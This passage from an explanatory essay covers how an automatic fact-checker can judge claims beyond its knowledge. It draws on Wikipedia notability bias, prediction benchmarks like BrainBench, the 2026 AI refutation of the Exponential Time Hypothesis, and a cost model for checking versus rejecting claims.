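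A test should report results for true claims separately. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) includes 40 true claims and 240 false ones, all about events the model reported having no reliable knowledge of. For 122 of the false claims, the model said it based its verdict on general knowledge. It could reject a story that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, for example, without having read about a particular meeting. For another 108, it said it had no reliable basis for a verdict, and the useful response to such claims is to search.

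Breaking news is even harder, because early reports conflict and the best sources may not have published yet. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models with web search, but mostly on older claims, and left breaking news to later research.

### People with thin records

Some people appear in few written sources, regardless of what they accomplished. Francesca Tripodi, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, studied one result of this in *Ms. Categorized* (2021), which tracked nominations for deletion on English Wikipedia from 2017 to 2020. Women were the subjects of fewer than one in five biographies but about a quarter of those nominated. Editors were also more likely to nominate the biography of a woman who met Wikipedia's criteria for inclusion than that of a man who did.

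These editors questioned whether the women were notable, not whether they existed. In 2018 a reviewer declined a draft about the physicist Donna Strickland because its references did not show that she qualified for an article. She won a Nobel Prize less than five months later. The reviewer had no reason to think that someone had made her up, so neither her case nor Tripodi's figures show how often people mistake real women for hoaxes.

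They still matter to an automatic checker, because notability and existence checks draw on the same newspapers, books and prize lists. Suppose that a search finds nothing about 10% of real male scientists and 20% of equally accomplished women. An empty search should then multiply the odds that the person is invented by up to 10 for a man but only up to 5 for a woman. A checker that uses the same factor for both will overstate the evidence against the women. If it flags every empty search, it will flag real women at twice the rate of real men.

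A developer could estimate separate miss rates for different groups, languages and periods. That would correct the size of the factor but not supply the missing sources. Staff registers, patents, museum catalogues and archives in the person's own language might provide those sources, since they record people whom journalists overlooked.

### New things and new findings

A checker can look for traces of a new thing even when the thing has no history. A museum that opened last week should have planning records, a street address and photographs from visitors. The earliest traces may be only days old, so the checker has to find out who made them and whether they depend on one another.

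When a finding is new, a search can confirm that the researchers exist and that their laboratory owns the right equipment, but it can't confirm the result, because nobody else has run the experiment yet. Judging whether the result is plausible then amounts to predicting how the experiment would turn out.

BrainBench, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024, tested how well language models can tell real neuroscience results from altered ones. Each question gave two versions of a recent paper's abstract. The background and methods were the same, but the researchers or GPT-4 had altered the results in one version. A model's answer was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model. The models averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 63% for human experts.

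The models chose correctly more often when the difference in perplexity between the two versions was larger. A checker could therefore give more weight to predictions based on larger differences, although this pattern alone is not enough to convert a perplexity score into a probability.

Later results are mixed. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 US survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and 0.90 for studies unpublished when OpenAI collected the training data. Survey responses may be easier to predict than laboratory results because the model's training data included a great deal about what people think.

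In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would work better. A specially trained model that could look up papers was right 77% of the time, while the strongest general models they tried did no better than guessing. The trained model's accuracy fell to about 64% on unpublished ideas. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may predict better.

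All such tests depend on the model having had no access to the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a developer's stated cutoff does not guarantee this, because the training data may include events from a few months later. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided the model has not changed since then and cannot search the web.

Even an accurate predictor would be poor at detecting fabricated results. BrainBench's false summaries contradicted what the experiments had found, but someone inventing data can choose the result that readers expect, which the predictor would then accept. The results it flagged would most often be real but surprising findings, which are among those most worth checking.

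### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted a conjecture that most experts had believed. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle about n variables that can each be true or false. Each condition in the puzzle names three variables and is met if at least one of them has the value the condition requires for it. The task is to determine whether any assignment meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps.

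Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, in 1999:

there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(c × n) steps in the worst case

The record seemed to support it. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* has a table of published algorithms, including one from 1979 that takes about 1.839ⁿ steps and one from 2011 that takes about 1.307ⁿ. The base had shrunk, but the exponent was still n.

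Seto also reproduces estimates by Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, who gave ETH a 70% chance of being true and a stronger version, SETH, a 25% chance. Williams described the numbers as "(obviously) nothing too rigorous", in a passage quoted on Stack Exchange. One outcome cannot show that a 70% estimate was badly calibrated, since three in ten claims given that probability should turn out to be false.

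Others were more confident. In a draft from about 2024, Bill Gasarch called ETH "widely believed", along with two conjectures about the speed of other computations. He published the draft in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after AI systems had refuted all three. His first reason for believing them was that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success. He said this was worth noting but was not mathematical evidence.

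That reasoning resembles an unsuccessful search for a fortress. Decades of failure showed that people could not easily find one, but this was weaker evidence about what a different kind of searcher would find.

OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October. Its algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows roughly as

2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

for some constant C. As n increases, log log n ÷ √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below c × n however small c is.

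A plausibility check would have given this announcement a low score because it contradicted expert opinion, came from a company with an interest in impressing people, and was made in a field where announcements of breakthroughs are often wrong. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Lance Fortnow argued that past surprises were a bad reason to expect more, because most theorems turn out as expected. Readers then posted links to three supposed solutions of P versus NP, a related problem that is still open.

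OpenAI's announcement differed from those because it came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A checked proof can make a claim probable even if it seemed very unlikely before. Suppose someone had put the chance that ETH was false at 1%, and a checked refutation was 10,000 times as likely to appear if ETH was false as if it was true. Seeing the refutation would raise that chance to 99%.

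The main remaining risk is that the computer has checked the wrong statement. Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the Lean statement for this result correctly expresses the intended theorem, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. Comparing the Lean statement with the intended theorem is far less work than checking the whole proof.

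Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was "toast". By then, Anthropic had released its own proof, and two other researchers had posted simpler ones. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification. These later versions added evidence because a proof that borrows another's idea, unlike a copied news story, can still be checked on its own.

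Szeider calculated that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation therefore makes no practical difference to solving 3-SAT, and running programs could not have shown that ETH is false.

The result also changes which other claims a checker should find plausible. Researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Fortnow points out that those conclusions may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them. A model trained before October 2026 might reject a correct new algorithm for contradicting a limit that depended on ETH.

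### When to verify and when to reject

A low score can lead to a check or to a rejection, and the better choice depends on what each would cost. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, V the cost of checking it, R the cost of rejecting it if it is true, and s the chance that a check settles the question. If the checker would otherwise reject the claim, checking saves s × (1 − p) × R on average. Rejecting without a check is therefore cheaper only if

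p > 1 − V ÷ (s × R)

The following costs are invented, with one unit equal to an hour of a reviewer's time.

| Situation | V | R | s | Reject unchecked only above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with a good library | 1 | 20 | 100% | 95% |
| Same reviewer, poorly documented subject | 1 | 20 | 10% | 50% |
| Chatbot that can search the web | 0.01 | 20 | 90% | 99.9% |

The chatbot should almost never deny a recent event without searching, because searching takes little effort. The second row shows how a sensible policy can still be unfair. When checks rarely succeed, a busy reviewer saves time by rejecting sooner, and so wrongly rejects more true claims about people with thin records. Giving those mistakes more weight or finding better sources would offset this.

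A claim that looks sound is worth checking if p is greater than V ÷ (s × A), where A is the harm done by accepting a false claim. A may be too small to justify checking a date in a footballer's biography, but for a drug dose it is large enough to justify checking claims that are very probably true.

The wording of a rejection also affects R. "I found no report of this" does less damage to someone asking about a real event than "That didn't happen", and it leaves them a reason to look elsewhere. Wikipedia can likewise leave an article in draft until someone finds a source, which delays an article on a real subject but does not label it a hoax.

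A contradiction, like the impossible date in the Bicholim hoax, can justify rejecting a claim at once. But a true claim about something new may not have been covered by any sources yet, so a checker that finds none should record what it searched and when, and search again later.
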